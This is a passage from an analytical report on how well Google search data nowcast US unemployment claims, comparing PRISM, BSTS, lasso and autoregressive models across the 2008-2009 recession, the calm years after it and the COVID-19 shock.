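Discounting also reduces the effective amount of data. By a standard formula, 156 weeks with these weights provide as much information as about 109 equally weighted weeks. That is fewer than PRISM's 130 coefficients, counting the constant, so the model would be unusable without the lasso. From 2008 to 2016, the lasso kept an average of 6.2 of the 25 search terms each week, and every term appeared at some point. Yi and colleagues take this turnover as a sign that the model adapts to changing search habits.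 That may be partly right, but arbitrary choices among near-identical terms would also produce turnover.

They also tested alternatives to most of their settings. The table gives the relative error of each version for nowcasts from 2007 to 2016. Relative error is the version's typical error (root mean squared error) divided by that of repeating the last published figure, so a value below 1 means the version was more accurate.

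| Version | Relative error |
|---|---|
| PRISM as published | 0.493 |
| Simpler seasonal adjustment | 0.496 |
| Elastic net instead of lasso | 0.497 |
| Ridge regression instead of lasso | 0.543 |
| Four-year window | 0.502 |
| Two-year window | 0.540 |
| No discount | 0.515 |
| Discount factor of 0.95 a week | 0.540 |

Several of these differences are too small to matter, and Yi and colleagues chose the discount partly because it did best in this same period. The larger differences are more informative. Ridge regression did worse, probably because it keeps all 129 predictors, including dozens of past weeks that add nothing. Discounting older data faster also made the estimates worse. A factor of 0.95 halves the weights every 13 or 14 weeks, which would help the model adapt to a sudden change, but over this decade the harm from fitting to fewer data outweighed that benefit.

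### Prediction intervals

PRISM gives a 95% interval as well as a single estimate. To calculate the typical error, it squares the errors of the last 52 nowcasts, averages the squares and takes the square root. The interval extends 1.96 times this typical error on either side of the estimate. With a typical error of 10,000 and an estimate of 220,000, the interval runs from 200,400 to 239,600.

This is simple, and it worked in ordinary conditions: from 2008 to 2016, 96.6% of the official figures fell inside the interval. But the width depends entirely on past errors. Suppose a shock makes the next nowcast wrong by 500,000. The interval for that week still extends only 19,600 either way. The miss then enters the calculation and raises the typical error to about 70,000, even if all the other errors stay at 10,000. The interval now extends about 137,000 either way, which may be far too wide, and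 it stays that wide for a year, until the bad week drops out of the calculation.

The calculation also assumes that errors are normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare. Yi and colleagues checked this assumption for 2008 to 2016 and found that it held except at a few points. Those exceptions matter most to someone watching for a sudden wave of job losses.

### A Bayesian alternative

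Bayesian structural time series (BSTS), the main rival to PRISM, handles the excess of search terms with probabilities instead of a penalty. It models claims as the sum of a trend, a seasonal pattern and a regression on searches. The trend and seasonal pattern can drift a little every week, and a Kalman filter tracks these hidden quantities by updating its estimates as data arrive. Each search term starts with a fixed probability of having a nonzero coefficient. *Predicting the Present with Bayesian Structural Time Series* (Scott and Varian, 2013) used 100 candidate queries whose past movements matched initial claims and set the expected number of useful ones at three, so each started with a probability of 3%. The program draws many plausible models and averages their forecasts. "Unemployment office" appeared in practically all of them, "filing for unemployment" in 94%, "idaho unemployment"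 in 47% and "sirius internet radio" in 14%. These percentages show how uncertain the selection is, which a single lasso fit does not. However, the standard version of BSTS estimates one fixed coefficient per search term for the whole period, while PRISM refits its coefficients every week. Kohns and Bhattacharjee (2022), in *Nowcasting Growth using Google Trends Data*, also criticise having to fix the expected number of useful terms in advance, and they propose versions that learn it from the data.

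Satellite radio was presumably included because interest in it happened to rise and fall at about the right times. Smeekes and Wijler (2019) similarly warn in *High-Dimensional Forecasting in the Presence of Unit Roots and Cointegration* that when series drift over long periods, penalised regression cannot properly distinguish a lasting relation from drifts that happen to coincide. The risk grows with the number of candidate series. They advise against fitting such models to the levels of drifting series. PRISM does this, although its short window and narrow list of terms limit the danger.

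### What has to stay the same

Each part of a model like PRISM depends on something in the past continuing.

| Part of the model | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|
| Official claims, the target | The rules for claiming, the share of jobless people who claim, and the share of claims that are genuine |
| List of search terms | The words people type when they lose a job, and their habit of typing them into Google |
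| Search index | Google's sampling and counting, and the volume of all other searches |
| Seasonal adjustment | The pattern of claims within the year, as it was over the past 13 years |
| Past claims | The speed at which a rise in claims builds up and fades |
| Search coefficients | The number of extra claims that go with each extra point on the index, including at levels the index has not reached before |
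| Selection by the lasso | The tendency of similar search terms to move together, so that one can stand in for the rest |
| Penalty set by cross-validation | The usefulness of searches relative to their noise, as it was in the 156-week window |
| Rolling window and discount | The pace of change, which has to be slow enough for a model that takes about 40 weeks to give new conditions half the weight |
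| Prediction interval | The size of the errors, as it was over the past 52 weeks |

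## How the method did in 2008–2009 and the quiet decade after

Yi and colleagues tested PRISM on the years 2007 to 2016, which cover the recession, the slow recovery and several calm years. For each week they refitted the model without any later claims data, then compared its nowcast with the official count. They also ran the model unchanged on 2017 to 2019. The benchmark is again the naive forecast, which repeats the last published figure.

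### PRISM from 2007 to 2019

Yi and colleagues report relative errors, which the table converts into claims per week. TBATS is a standard smoothing method that uses only past claims.

| Method | Typical error, 2007–2016 (relative error) | Typical error, 2017–2019 (relative error) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 50,551 (1) | 27,941 (1) |
| TBATS | 35,900 (0.711) | 19,500 (0.699) |
| PRISM without searches | 32,700 (0.647) | 15,400 (0.550) |
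| BSTS with searches | 29,700 (0.588) | 25,700 (0.921) |
| PRISM with searches | 24,900 (0.493) | 13,900 (0.497) |

PRISM halved the naive error in both periods, and Yi and colleagues take this consistency as evidence that the model is robust. But searches account for the smaller part of the improvement. The naive forecast is easy to beat on claims as filed, because it misses every seasonal swing. In 2007–2016, PRISM without searches reduced the naive error by about 17,800 claims, and adding searches cut the remaining error by another 7,800, or 24%. In 2017–2019, adding searches cut it by only about 1,500, or 10%. Although searches contributed less in these calm years, the relative error stayed near 0.5 only because the rest of the model did better.

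The smaller gain was still statistically significant. A Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether two forecasts differ in accuracy by more than chance would explain, gave p-values below 0.0001 for the nowcasts in both periods.

Searches helped most when the other methods missed badly. In 2007–2016, they cut PRISM's typical error by 24%, but its mean absolute error, which gives large misses less weight, by only 18%. PRISM also became much more accurate relative to its rivals in 2009. BSTS shows the same pattern. *Fitting Bayesian structural time series with the bsts R package* (Scott, 2017) added up the errors of three versions of BSTS week by week. Around the spike in claims near 2009, the version without Google data accumulated errors faster, while the two versions with it kept accumulating them at about their earlier rate. Letting BSTS use more search terms did not make it more accurate.

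BSTS did much worse after 2016, when it was barely better than the naive forecast and far behind PRISM without search data. Yi and colleagues ran BSTS on its default settings, so a specialist could probably have improved its score. Even so, a model with search data can easily forecast less accurately than a model without it that handles the seasons better.

Borup and colleagues' test begins in 2015, so it provides a separate check on the calm years. Before the pandemic, the most important predictor in every model they fitted was the latest available claims figure. Like Choi and Varian's results, this suggests that searches add little when claims are steady.

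### Forecasting further ahead

PRISM can also forecast claims up to three weeks ahead. The table gives the reduction in typical error from adding searches.

| Forecast for | 2007–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The current week | 7,800 (24%) | 1,500 (10%) |
| One week ahead | 3,000 (9%) | 400 (3%) |
| Two weeks ahead | 3,200 (9%) | 500 (3%) |
| Three weeks ahead | 4,000 (10%) | 300 (2%) |

The drop after the current week follows from PRISM's assumption that searches reflect only the same week's claims. Under that assumption, search data can improve a forecast of next week's claims only by improving the estimate of this week's.

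Suppose a forecaster can estimate this week's claims to within 10,000 without search data and 7,000 with it, a gain of 30%, and that each new week adds an unpredictable change of about 10,000. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the error for next week is √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 thousand without search data and √(7² + 10²) = 12.2 thousand with it. The gain therefore falls to 14% for next week and 7% for three weeks ahead.

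In the actual results for 2007–2016, the gain stopped falling after one week. Some people who expect a layoff may look up benefits before they lose their jobs, and their searches would then give some warning of later claims. In 2017–2019 there was hardly any gain.

### Searches for "jobs" and the unemployment rate

Two Bank of Italy economists, D'Amuri and Marcucci (2012), tested search data on a different target, the monthly US unemployment rate, in *The predictive power of Google searches in forecasting unemployment*. They used the index for "jobs", after subtracting searches for "Steve Jobs", and compared more than 500 models, some with search data and some without. Search data begin in 2004, so they also included models without them that could use data going back to 1967.

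They repeated the comparison for test periods that started before, during and after the worst of the recession, all ending in June 2011. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, of the best model of each kind when forecasting one month ahead. It also shows the result of a procedure that discards models until the remaining ones are statistically indistinguishable.

| Test starts | Best model with searches | Best model without, data since 1967 | Models with searches among those remaining |
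|---|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | 0.161 | 0.167 | 37 of 162 |
| October 2008 | 0.138 | 0.170 | 14 of 18 |
| July 2009 | 0.152 | 0.161 | 35 of 162 |

D'Amuri and Marcucci's conclusion that searches are the best leading indicator of the unemployment rate seems too strong. In the main test, which starts in March 2007, the best search model beat the best long-run model by 0.006 percentage points. The difference was not statistically significant, and the government publishes the rate to only one decimal place. Searches had a clear advantage only in the test that starts in October 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

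The comparison also slightly favours the models with search data, because it sets the best of 264 of them against the best of only 128 long-run models without it. The more models a researcher tries, the better the best one will look by luck alone. Each test period had a different best model, and the best in the main test came eighth in the test starting in October 2008, so a forecaster at the time would not have known which to use.

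Search data improved unemployment-rate forecasts more at longer horizons, whereas the opposite was true for weekly claims. The advantage over the best long-run model grew from about 4% one month ahead to 9% three months ahead, although that difference was not significant either. But in the state-level forecasts, the share of best models that used search data fell from 70% at one month to 39% at three.

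Other researchers also disagree about how far ahead search data can improve forecasts. Borup and Schütte (2019), in *In Search of a Job*, built 172 search series starting from "jobs" and found that they predicted US employment growth at both short and long horizons. But Tuhkuri (2015), in *Google Searches Predict Unemployment*, used searches about unemployment benefits to predict the unemployment rate, and found modest, episodic gains only at short horizons. The choice of search terms may explain part of the difference. People look up benefits around the time they lose a job, but they may search for jobs for as long as they are out of work.

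A search term that helps predict one target can be useless for another. When Yi and colleagues applied D'Amuri and Marcucci's method to weekly claims for 2007–2016, its typical error was about 64,800 claims, or 1.281 times the error from repeating the last figure.

### Hindsight in the choice of terms

D'Amuri and Marcucci checked whether any search series that resembled unemployment would have done as well as "jobs". They used Google Correlate to find the searches most closely correlated with the unemployment rate from January 2004 to February 2007. The best match, with a correlation of 0.98, was "dos", an abbreviation for an old computer operating system and for the Department of State. Models with "dos" did not make the top 15 at any horizon. This supports using terms with an obvious link to job loss, though the check tested only one irrelevant word.

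The "dos" result also shows how choosing terms after the fact can cause look-ahead bias, in which a test uses information that a forecaster would not have had at the time. A researcher who picks terms because they match a finished series will include some that match by accident, and testing on that same series cannot reveal which ones.

PRISM's test has this problem. Its list of 25 search terms dates from January 2018, so its nowcasts of the 2008 recession used terms chosen ten years later. A forecaster in early 2007 would have had little reason to include one of them, "unemployment extension", because interest in extended benefits grew with the recession. Nor was 2017 a clean test. Yi and colleagues describe 2017–2019 as completely out of sample because they froze the model at the end of 2016, but the list of terms dates from a year later.

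The bias is probably modest. Most of the 25 terms would have occurred to anybody in 2007. The gain from searches shrank after 2016, when there was less hindsight, but the calm labour market is a simpler explanation. A fair test on 2008 would still need a list of terms from 2007.

The same objection applies to *Forecasting Initial Unemployment Claims using Google Searches* (Williams, 2020). Williams chose "unemployment office" after experimenting with data from 2004 to March 2020. His model used only that term and the week of the year, and its typical error was 48,000 claims on the data he used to fit it. Tuhkuri's approach is safer because he listed 125 terms about benefits and kept the 13 that people searched for most, regardless of how well they fit unemployment.

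### Why the recession was a mild test

The recession developed slowly, which suited a model like PRISM however well its search terms were chosen. It began in December 2007, and seasonally adjusted claims peaked at 665,000 in the week ending 28 March 2009, according to Borup and colleagues. PRISM therefore had about 69 weeks to adapt. By the peak, its discount factor gave those weeks about 70% of the total weight in the regression.

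The weekly changes were also small on average. The lowest weekly figure in D'Amuri and Marcucci's data for 2004 to mid-2011 is 282,000. Even if claims had risen from there to the peak in a single year, they would have risen by an average of about 7,400 a week, well below PRISM's typical error of 24,900. A model that relied heavily on last week's figure would never have been far behind for long.

Past data also partly covered the levels that claims reached. The 2009 peak was about 2.4 times the lowest figure, so the regression had to extrapolate somewhat, but not to a different scale. Claims as filed also jump every winter, so each three-year window already contained weeks with many claims and many searches. The good results for 2008–2009 therefore show that PRISM could follow a gradual, moderate rise. They give little indication of how it would handle a sudden one, such as in March 2020,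 when claims reached about ten times the 2009 peak within weeks.

Even in this period, searches sometimes rose for reasons other than job loss. Tuhkuri's index of benefit searches jumped in July 2010, when President Obama signed an extension of unemployment benefits, and again in January 2014, when the extended benefits ended. People already receiving benefits had good reason to look up both changes, but they were not filing new claims. Williams found the 2014 spike in the Google topic "unemployment benefits" and chose a narrower term partly for that reason. PRISM's list includes both "unemployment extension" and "unemployment benefits".

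### Rising unemployment with few claims

In early 2008, as in 2026, initial claims were low and hiring was weak. Williams points out that unemployment rose early in the recession mostly because employers slowed their hiring, and less because of layoffs. Claims stayed relatively low for most of 2008 and then rose rapidly in 2009.

Unemployment can rise without an increase in claims because it depends on how many people leave unemployment as well as how many enter it. Suppose 2 million people become unemployed each month and 2 million find work, so the total stays the same. If employers then hire 10% fewer of them, unemployment rises by 200,000 in a month, even though no more people than usual have lost jobs or filed claims. PRISM's low error in 2008 therefore shows that it predicted claims well, but doesn't show that it detected the downturn early.

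Searches for "jobs" should in principle do better in such a period, because people who cannot find work keep looking. The evidence is mixed. In D'Amuri and Marcucci's 2012 charts, models with and without searches were about equally accurate at the start of the recession, and the search model became more accurate only after Lehman's collapse. The published version, *The predictive power of Google searches in forecasting US unemployment* (D'Amuri and Marcucci, 2017), reports that search models did particularly well at the turning point when the recession began. It also reports that employers' expectations, with a longer run of data, predicted unemployment better at short horizons.

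Searches for "jobs" have a further weakness when hiring slows, because they include searches by people who already have a job. D'Amuri and Marcucci note that economists normally expect employed people to look for new jobs less in a downturn. A fall in their searches could hide some of the rise among the unemployed. If AI mainly reduces hiring, early 2008 is a closer precedent than the surge in claims a year later, but the evidence in favour of search data is weakest for that part of the recession.

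## How the method did in the COVID-19 shock

Americans filed 250,869 initial unemployment claims in the week ending 14 March 2020, 2,898,392 the following week, and 6,203,348 in the week ending 4 April. *Nowcasting Unemployment Insurance Claims in the Time of COVID-19* (Larson and Sinclair, 2020) gives these figures as the Department of Labor first published them, before seasonal adjustment. The highest earlier count in its data, which begin in 1998, was about 954,000, near the end of the 2008–2009 recession. PRISM had more than a year to adapt before claims peaked in that recession, but only three weeks in 2020.

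### What people searched for in March 2020

Two economists, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Aaron Sojourner, tracked daily searches for "file for unemployment", and the Economic Policy Institute published their index. With its 26 March peak set to 100, the index was 1 or 2 every day from 22 February to 11 March. It reached 7 on Sunday 15 March, 29 on Monday and 68 on Friday. *Google Searches Predict Initial Unemployment Claims* (2024), from NERCRD, a rural research centre at Penn State, also dates the rise in national searches to 16 March. The first official count of the surge in claims came out on 26 March, so the index gave ten days' warning.

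It was a less reliable guide to how many people were filing.

| Week ending | Average search index | Change on week before | Claims as filed | Change on week before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | 2.7 | | 251,000 | |
| 21 March | 44.7 | 16.5 times | 2,898,000 | 11.6 times |
| 28 March | 72.6 | 1.6 times | 5,824,000 | 2.0 times |

Searches rose faster than claims in the week ending 21 March and more slowly in the week after. A filing backlog probably explains part of this. The Joint Economic Committee's *Thursday's Initial Unemployment Claims Will Be Key for Estimating*, a briefing from the U.S. Congress, describes jammed offices and phone lines and websites that could not process claims. Someone who searched on Tuesday might not have been able to file until the following week. Searches prompted by news would also have raised the index early, and the daily data cannot separate this effect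 from that of the backlog.

Rounding also hid larger changes than usual. With the March peak set to 100, Google would have shown a 31% rise in February, from 1.6 to 2.1, as no change, because both values round to 2.

### Forecasts made before the first official count

On 23 March, three days before the release, Williams forecast that claims for the week ending 21 March would top 1.6 million. His model predicts claims as filed, before seasonal adjustment. That figure was 2.9 million, so his forecast was about 45% too low. The seasonally adjusted headline figure was 3.3 million, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Coronavirus job losses for the past two weeks could match two years* (2020).

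Williams's forecast was too low because of the search term he chose. Searches for "unemployment office" had risen about sevenfold, and his equation predicted a roughly proportional rise in claims, but actual claims rose nearly twelvefold. Searches for "file for unemployment" rose more than sixteenfold in the same week, so a similar model using that phrase would probably have forecast far too many claims. Either phrase would have seemed a sensible choice beforehand. Williams advised caution about extrapolating so far beyond past experience.

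Goldsmith-Pinkham and Sojourner forecast 3.4 million claims for the same week, in an analysis reprinted in Common Dreams' *Coronavirus Pandemic Has Led to Record-Breaking Spike in Weekly Unemployment Insurance* (2020). They relied mainly on news reports in which many state offices gave the number of claims they had received in the first days of the week. They scaled these numbers up to a full week, assuming that a weekday brings three times as many claims as a weekend day. This gave them estimates for 35 states and the District of Columbia, which together had accounted for 78% of recent national claims. They assumed that claims had grown at the same average rate in the other 15 states.

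They used searches to check that assumption. States with and without news reports had similar average increases in searches for "file for unemployment", and using searches to fill in the missing states gave a similar national total. State counts are not seasonally adjusted, so their forecast was about 17% too high. It was much closer than Williams's forecast, but mostly because it used actual counts of claims.

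Goldman Sachs had forecast 2.25 million unemployment claims, according to the Joint Economic Committee. The Chicago Fed reports that the few forecasters who were not surprised by the large increases that spring had typically used early state reports, search data or both. In *Using the Eye of the Storm to Predict the Wave of Covid-19* (2020), Chicago Fed economists Aaronson, Brave and colleagues predicted much of the surge by applying the relation between searches and claims after past hurricanes.

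### PRISM from March to July 2020

Yi and colleagues ran PRISM on 18 weeks of the pandemic and reported the results in three-week windows. The table gives errors relative to the naive forecast. Of the three methods, only TBATS does not use search data.

| Weeks ending | PRISM | BSTS | TBATS | Naive error, in claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March to 4 April | 0.684 | 0.543 | 1.862 | 2,362,454 |
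| 11 to 25 April | 0.257 | 0.838 | 0.432 | 932,295 |
| 2 to 16 May | 0.607 | 0.910 | 0.425 | 488,192 |
| 23 May to 6 June | 0.538 | 0.749 | 1.497 | 232,074 |
| 13 to 27 June | 0.574 | 1.009 | 4.496 | 59,761 |
| 4 to 18 July | 0.629 | 1.327 | 1.817 | 105,392 |

In the first window, PRISM's typical error was about 1.6 million claims, more than 100 times its error in 2017–2019 but still 32% lower than the naive forecast's. BSTS had a smaller error of about 1.3 million, while TBATS's error was almost twice the naive forecast's. In the second window, PRISM's error fell to about 240,000. BSTS improved less and by July was worse than the naive forecast.

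Yi and colleagues write that PRISM was the most accurate method in five of the six windows, but their figures show that it was in only four. BSTS was more accurate in the first window and TBATS in early May. The paper gives no 2020 results for PRISM without search data. TBATS is the nearest substitute, but it differs from PRISM in many ways besides lacking search data.

Forecasts further ahead were less useful. Between 11 April and 18 July, PRISM's relative error was 0.489 one week ahead, 0.530 two weeks ahead and 0.997 three weeks ahead. The three-week forecasts were about as accurate as repeating the last figure.

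### Searches against emergency declarations

Larson and Sinclair tested a simpler use of search data and reached a less favourable result. Every Thursday from 12 March to 14 May 2020, they estimated claims for the week in progress, using only data available that morning. Their search models used one keyword, "unemployment". One model used national data, and another used data for the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. They also fitted autoregressive models to the logarithm of claims.

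The preferred model used the dates on which states declared an emergency, from Washington on 29 February to Pennsylvania and West Virginia on 16 March, and no search data. It measured each state's claims relative to a week in mid-February and estimated a separate coefficient for each number of weeks since the declaration. With data up to mid-May, it estimated that claims were about 17 times their February level one week after a declaration, 29 times after two weeks and 35 times after three. The model could therefore forecast claims in states that declared late from what had already happened in states that declared early.

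The table shows how far each model was above or below the first official count.

| Week ending | Emergency declarations | State searches | National searches | National autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | −20% | −20% | −20% | −16% |
| 21 March | −90% | −91% | −80% | −91% |
| 28 March | −27% | −50% | −36% | −71% |
| 4 April | +4% | +49% | +22% | −25% |
| 11 April | +16% | +9% | −60% | +6% |
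| 18 April | +4% | +28% | +48% | −1% |
| 25 April | −14% | +22% | +22% | +5% |
| 2 May | +8% | +16% | +30% | +6% |
| 9 May | +16% | +11% | −14% | +6% |
| 16 May | +10% | 0% | +26% | −5% |

Every model missed the first jump. The declarations model was clearly the best for the next two weeks, and from late April the autoregressive model was usually the most accurate.

The state search model forecast 257,000 claims for the week ending 21 March, far too few, even though searches were already soaring. Its data began in February, and searches had almost no relation to claims in those few calm weeks, so its coefficients were close to zero. Once the count for 21 March was added, the coefficient on current searches jumped to 7.2, and the model forecast 9.2 million claims for the week ending 4 April, 3 million too many. By mid-May the coefficient had fallen to 0.9. The national search model had data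 back to 2014, so its coefficients reflected some relation between searches and claims. It forecast 581,000 claims for the week ending 21 March, more than double the previous week's count but still 80% too low.

The declarations model benefited from some hindsight. Larson and Sinclair published their first version in June 2020, when it was clear that claims had surged after the declarations. A forecaster in mid-March would have had to guess that these dates mattered. The model also depends on an event that reaches different states at different known times, and many shocks include no such event.

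### The two studies on the same weeks

Larson and Sinclair published every forecast, so their errors can be calculated for the same three-week windows that Yi and colleagues used. The table gives typical errors, measured in number of claims.

| Method | 21 March to 4 April | 11 to 25 April | 2 to 16 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSTS, with searches | 1,280,000 | 780,000 | 440,000 |
| PRISM, with searches | 1,620,000 | 240,000 | 300,000 |
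| Emergency declarations | 1,750,000 | 540,000 | 280,000 |
| National searches, one keyword | 1,960,000 | 2,140,000 | 620,000 |
| Naive forecast | 2,360,000 | 930,000 | 490,000 |
| National autoregressive model | 2,970,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 |

On this view, the studies disagree much less. In the first window, all three national models with search data beat both the naive forecast and the autoregressive model. Even the one-keyword model's error was a third smaller than the autoregressive model's. From 11 April, a plain autoregressive model was more accurate than every model with search data, including PRISM. PRISM had a low relative error of 0.257, but a model with three past values of claims did slightly better in the same weeks, so PRISM's result doesn't show that search data helped.

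PRISM and BSTS had one advantage in this comparison, because they used searches from the whole week while Larson and Sinclair's models had only two days of searches.

### A model with 103 search terms

Borup and colleagues used far more search data than either of the other studies. Their models used daily values of 103 search terms for the latest seven days, plus one past value of claims, for a total of 722 predictors (7 × 103 + 1). They fitted these models with the lasso, the elastic net and with neural networks, which can also capture curved relationships. They refitted every model weekly on a rolling window of ten years, or about 520 weeks.

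They made ten estimates for each week, the first on the Monday of that week and the last on the Wednesday before the official release. The table shows some of these estimates for claims as filed, tested from January 2015 to early August 2020. In this table, relative error is each model's error compared with that of an autoregressive model.

| Estimate made on | Days of searches from the target week | Autoregressive error, in claims | Lasso | Neural network with two hidden layers |
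|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday of the week | 0 | 569,418 | 0.745 | 0.841 |
| Thursday of the week | 3 | 352,507 | 0.648 | 0.523 |
| Saturday of the week | 5 | 352,507 | 0.552 | 0.433 |
| Monday after the week | 7 | 352,507 | 0.497 | 0.368 |

The best of the five methods had a relative error of 0.368, a 63% reduction. But nobody could have known in advance which method that would be. An average of all five had a relative error of 0.434 on the same Monday, which is probably a fairer guide to what a forecaster could have achieved.

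Nearly all of this gain came from the spring of 2020, because a few huge misses dominate the typical error. The autoregressive model anticipated almost none of the jump in the week ending 21 March, missing by over 2.6 million claims. That week accounts for about a fifth of its total squared error over more than five and a half years. If its typical error before the pandemic was about 28,000 claims, like that of the naive forecast in 2017–2019, those roughly 270 weeks account for less than 1%. A model could therefore have been slightly worse than the benchmark in every calm week and still have cut the overall error by half.

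Borup and colleagues tested whether the gain from search data depended on the level of claims. When claims were at their pre-crisis average, none of the search models was significantly more accurate than the benchmark. However, the enormous errors of 2020 make the estimate for ordinary weeks imprecise, so searches may still have helped in those weeks. The search models' advantage grew significantly as claims rose above the pre-crisis average. In a second test, they were significantly more accurate even in weeks without strict COVID-19 measures, but the gain in squared error was less than a thousandth of the gain under strict measures. The paper reports identical results for adjusted and unadjusted claims, so one set is probably a copying error.

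This fits PRISM's results for 2017–2019, when search data improved forecasts by a significant but small amount. If AI layoffs build up slowly, claims could stay near normal levels for a long time, and search data would then add little to forecasts based on past claims.

### How much weight the searches received

The pandemic also changed which predictors the models used. Borup and colleagues measured a predictor's importance by how much the estimate varies across that predictor's past values, then expressed it as a share of the total for all predictors. The table gives the search terms' combined share in the lasso, and past claims make up the rest.

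| Estimate made on | Data to the end of 2019 | Data to the end of July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday of the week | 57% | 72% |
| Thursday of the week | 67% | 75% |
| Saturday of the week | 54% | 100% |
| Monday after the week | 77% | 100% |

Searches already had more than half the weight before the pandemic, although they improved accuracy little. That weight was spread over many terms, including "workers compensation", "unemployment phone number" and the names of particular states. Once the data included the pandemic, terms about applying for benefits, such as "file for unemployment" and "how to file for unemployment", became more prominent. In the Monday estimate made after the week had ended, the lasso gave past claims no weight and Saturday's searches 73%.

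The model's shift towards filing searches is encouraging, but only about 20 of the 520 weeks in the window came from the pandemic, all from one episode. The new weights reflect a sudden wave of layoffs in which most people searched for the same thing at once. There is little reason to expect them to suit a calm labour market, where last week's claims are usually the best single predictor.

Refitting also could not help with the first jump, because the training data did not yet contain one. The neural network with two hidden layers did better than the lasso that week because it already gave searches more weight (95% against 77% in the estimate made the following Monday). Once the data included the first very large count, weekly refitting let the search coefficients grow.

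### Why the studies disagree

Borup and colleagues found large gains from using search data, while Larson and Sinclair concluded that other models outperformed search-based ones in nearly all periods. Differences in the studies' designs explain much of this disagreement.

| | Yi and colleagues | Larson and Sinclair | Borup and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search terms | 25 | 1 | 103, on each of 7 days |
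| Searches from the target week | Whole week | Sunday and Monday | None to the whole week |
| Main benchmark | Last published figure | Emergency declarations and autoregression in logarithms | Autoregression in claims |
| Test period | 18 weeks of 2020 | 10 weeks of 2020 | January 2015 to August 2020 |

A model that relies on one keyword is vulnerable to sampling noise and to any change in how people use that word. Larson and Sinclair found little difference when they used "file for unemployment" in place of "unemployment", but using both improved the national forecast. They suggest that combining the keywords reduces sampling error. A larger set also lets the regression give more weight to filing terms, whereas "unemployment" alone captures searches for news as well as searches about filing.

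Timing mattered a great deal in March. On Thursday 19 March, Larson and Sinclair could see search data only up to Monday 16 March. The index for "file for unemployment" averaged 18 over that Sunday and Monday, but 44.7 over the full week. In Borup and colleagues' results, adding the missing days reduced the lasso's typical error from about 228,000 claims on Thursday to 175,000 on the following Monday, using the same 103 terms. But even the Thursday estimate beat the benchmark by 35%, so timing is only part of the explanation.

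The two autoregressive benchmarks performed very differently. Borup and colleagues fitted theirs to the number of claims. After claims rose from 2.9 million to 6 million in a week, that one observation strongly influenced the fitted line, and the model substantially overestimated claims in the first two weeks of April. Larson and Sinclair used logarithms, in which a rise from 2.9 million to 6 million counts the same as a rise from 290,000 to 600,000. Their national model underestimated the peak by 25% but was never more than about 6% off after that, which made it a much harder benchmark to beat in April and May.

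The choice of error measure matters even over Larson and Sinclair's ten weeks. Their national search model missed by 1.34 million claims on average, compared with 0.93 million for their national autoregressive model. But the two models' root-mean-square errors, which give large misses more weight, were almost identical at 1.63 million claims. The autoregressive model made a few enormous errors in March, while the search model made large ones well into April.

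Together, the studies support using searches in the first two or three weeks of a sudden shock, particularly with several terms and a full week of data. After that, the official counts had caught up, and past claims alone were usually enough.

### Changes in the claims themselves

The meaning of a claim also changed during the test. Besides loosening the rules for regular benefits, Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) for people who did not qualify, such as the self-employed. The government counted these claims separately. In the week ending 29 August 2020, states received 833,352 regular initial claims and 759,482 new PUA claims, according to Haver Analytics' *New Seasonal Adjustment Complicates U.S. State Claims Data*. A freelancer who searched "file for unemployment" and then claimed PUA therefore raised the search index without adding to the regular claims that nowcasters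 were trying to predict.

Fraud inflated some counts, as it did in Texas in September 2025, and so did mistakes. Connecticut's count for the week ending 9 May was first reported as 298,680, when the correct figure was about 30,000. Larson and Sinclair corrected the error by hand. It would otherwise have raised that week's national total by about 11%.

Seasonal adjustment caused a larger distortion. The Department of Labor was using multiplicative factors, which change each week's count by a percentage set for that week of the year. In late March 2019, this added 31,000 claims, raising the count from 180,000 to 211,000. In the week ending 28 March 2020, a similar percentage added about 800,000, raising the count from 5.8 million to a published 6.6 million. The adjustment was about 25 times larger than in 2019, although the usual seasonal pattern of layoffs had not grown by that much.

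The Labor Department switched to additive factors, which add or subtract a fixed number of claims, in September 2020. It explained that multiplicative factors can systematically over- or under-adjust a series after a large shift in its level (quoted in Axios' *Labor Department admits seasonal adjustment distorted unemployment data*, 2020). The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which calculates the factors, had recommended the change (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The challenges of seasonal adjustment during the COVID-19 pandemic*).

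The switch made adjusted claims appear to fall from 1,011,000 to 881,000 in a week. Haver Analytics applied the new method to both weeks and found that claims had risen slightly, to 883,000. A model fitted to the published series would have treated the change of method as a fall of 130,000 claims.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics now applies additive factors to the adjusted series for every week from 21 March 2020 to 19 June 2021, including the months before the switch. A researcher who tests a nowcast on today's adjusted series is therefore not using the numbers that forecasters saw in the spring of 2020. Claims as filed avoid this problem, and Yi and colleagues, Williams, and Larson and Sinclair all used them. Borup and colleagues tested both series and found large gains from searches in each, up to 63% for claims as filed and 56% for adjusted claims.

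## Why the regression fails when relations change, and which repairs help

In March 2020, every model in Larson and Sinclair's test missed the first jump in claims by at least 80%. A miss like that can happen because the link between searching and claiming has changed, the penalty has shrunk the search coefficient too far, or searches have moved outside the range in which a straight line fits. The cause matters because a repair for one of these problems can make another worse.

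### What goes into one forecast error

This illustration uses the setup of the earlier lasso example. Searches and claims are both standardised. A rise of one standard deviation in searches used to go with a rise of 0.15 standard deviations in claims, and the penalty shrank the estimated slope to 0.05. The true slope then changes to 1.0, and searches rise by 20 standard deviations in the same week. The last column assumes a standard deviation of 50,000 claims.

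| Slope | Rise in standard deviations | Rise in claims |
|---|---|---|
| True slope after the change, 1.0 | 20 | 1,000,000 |
| Old slope without the penalty, 0.15 | 3 | 150,000 |
| Old slope with the penalty, 0.05 | 1 | 50,000 |

The penalised model's prediction is 19 standard deviations too low. The changed slope accounts for 17 of them, because even an unpenalised model would have predicted 3 instead of 20. The penalty accounts for the other 2. Going back to ordinary regression would therefore have removed only about a tenth of the error, and would have brought back the unstable coefficients that the penalty prevents.

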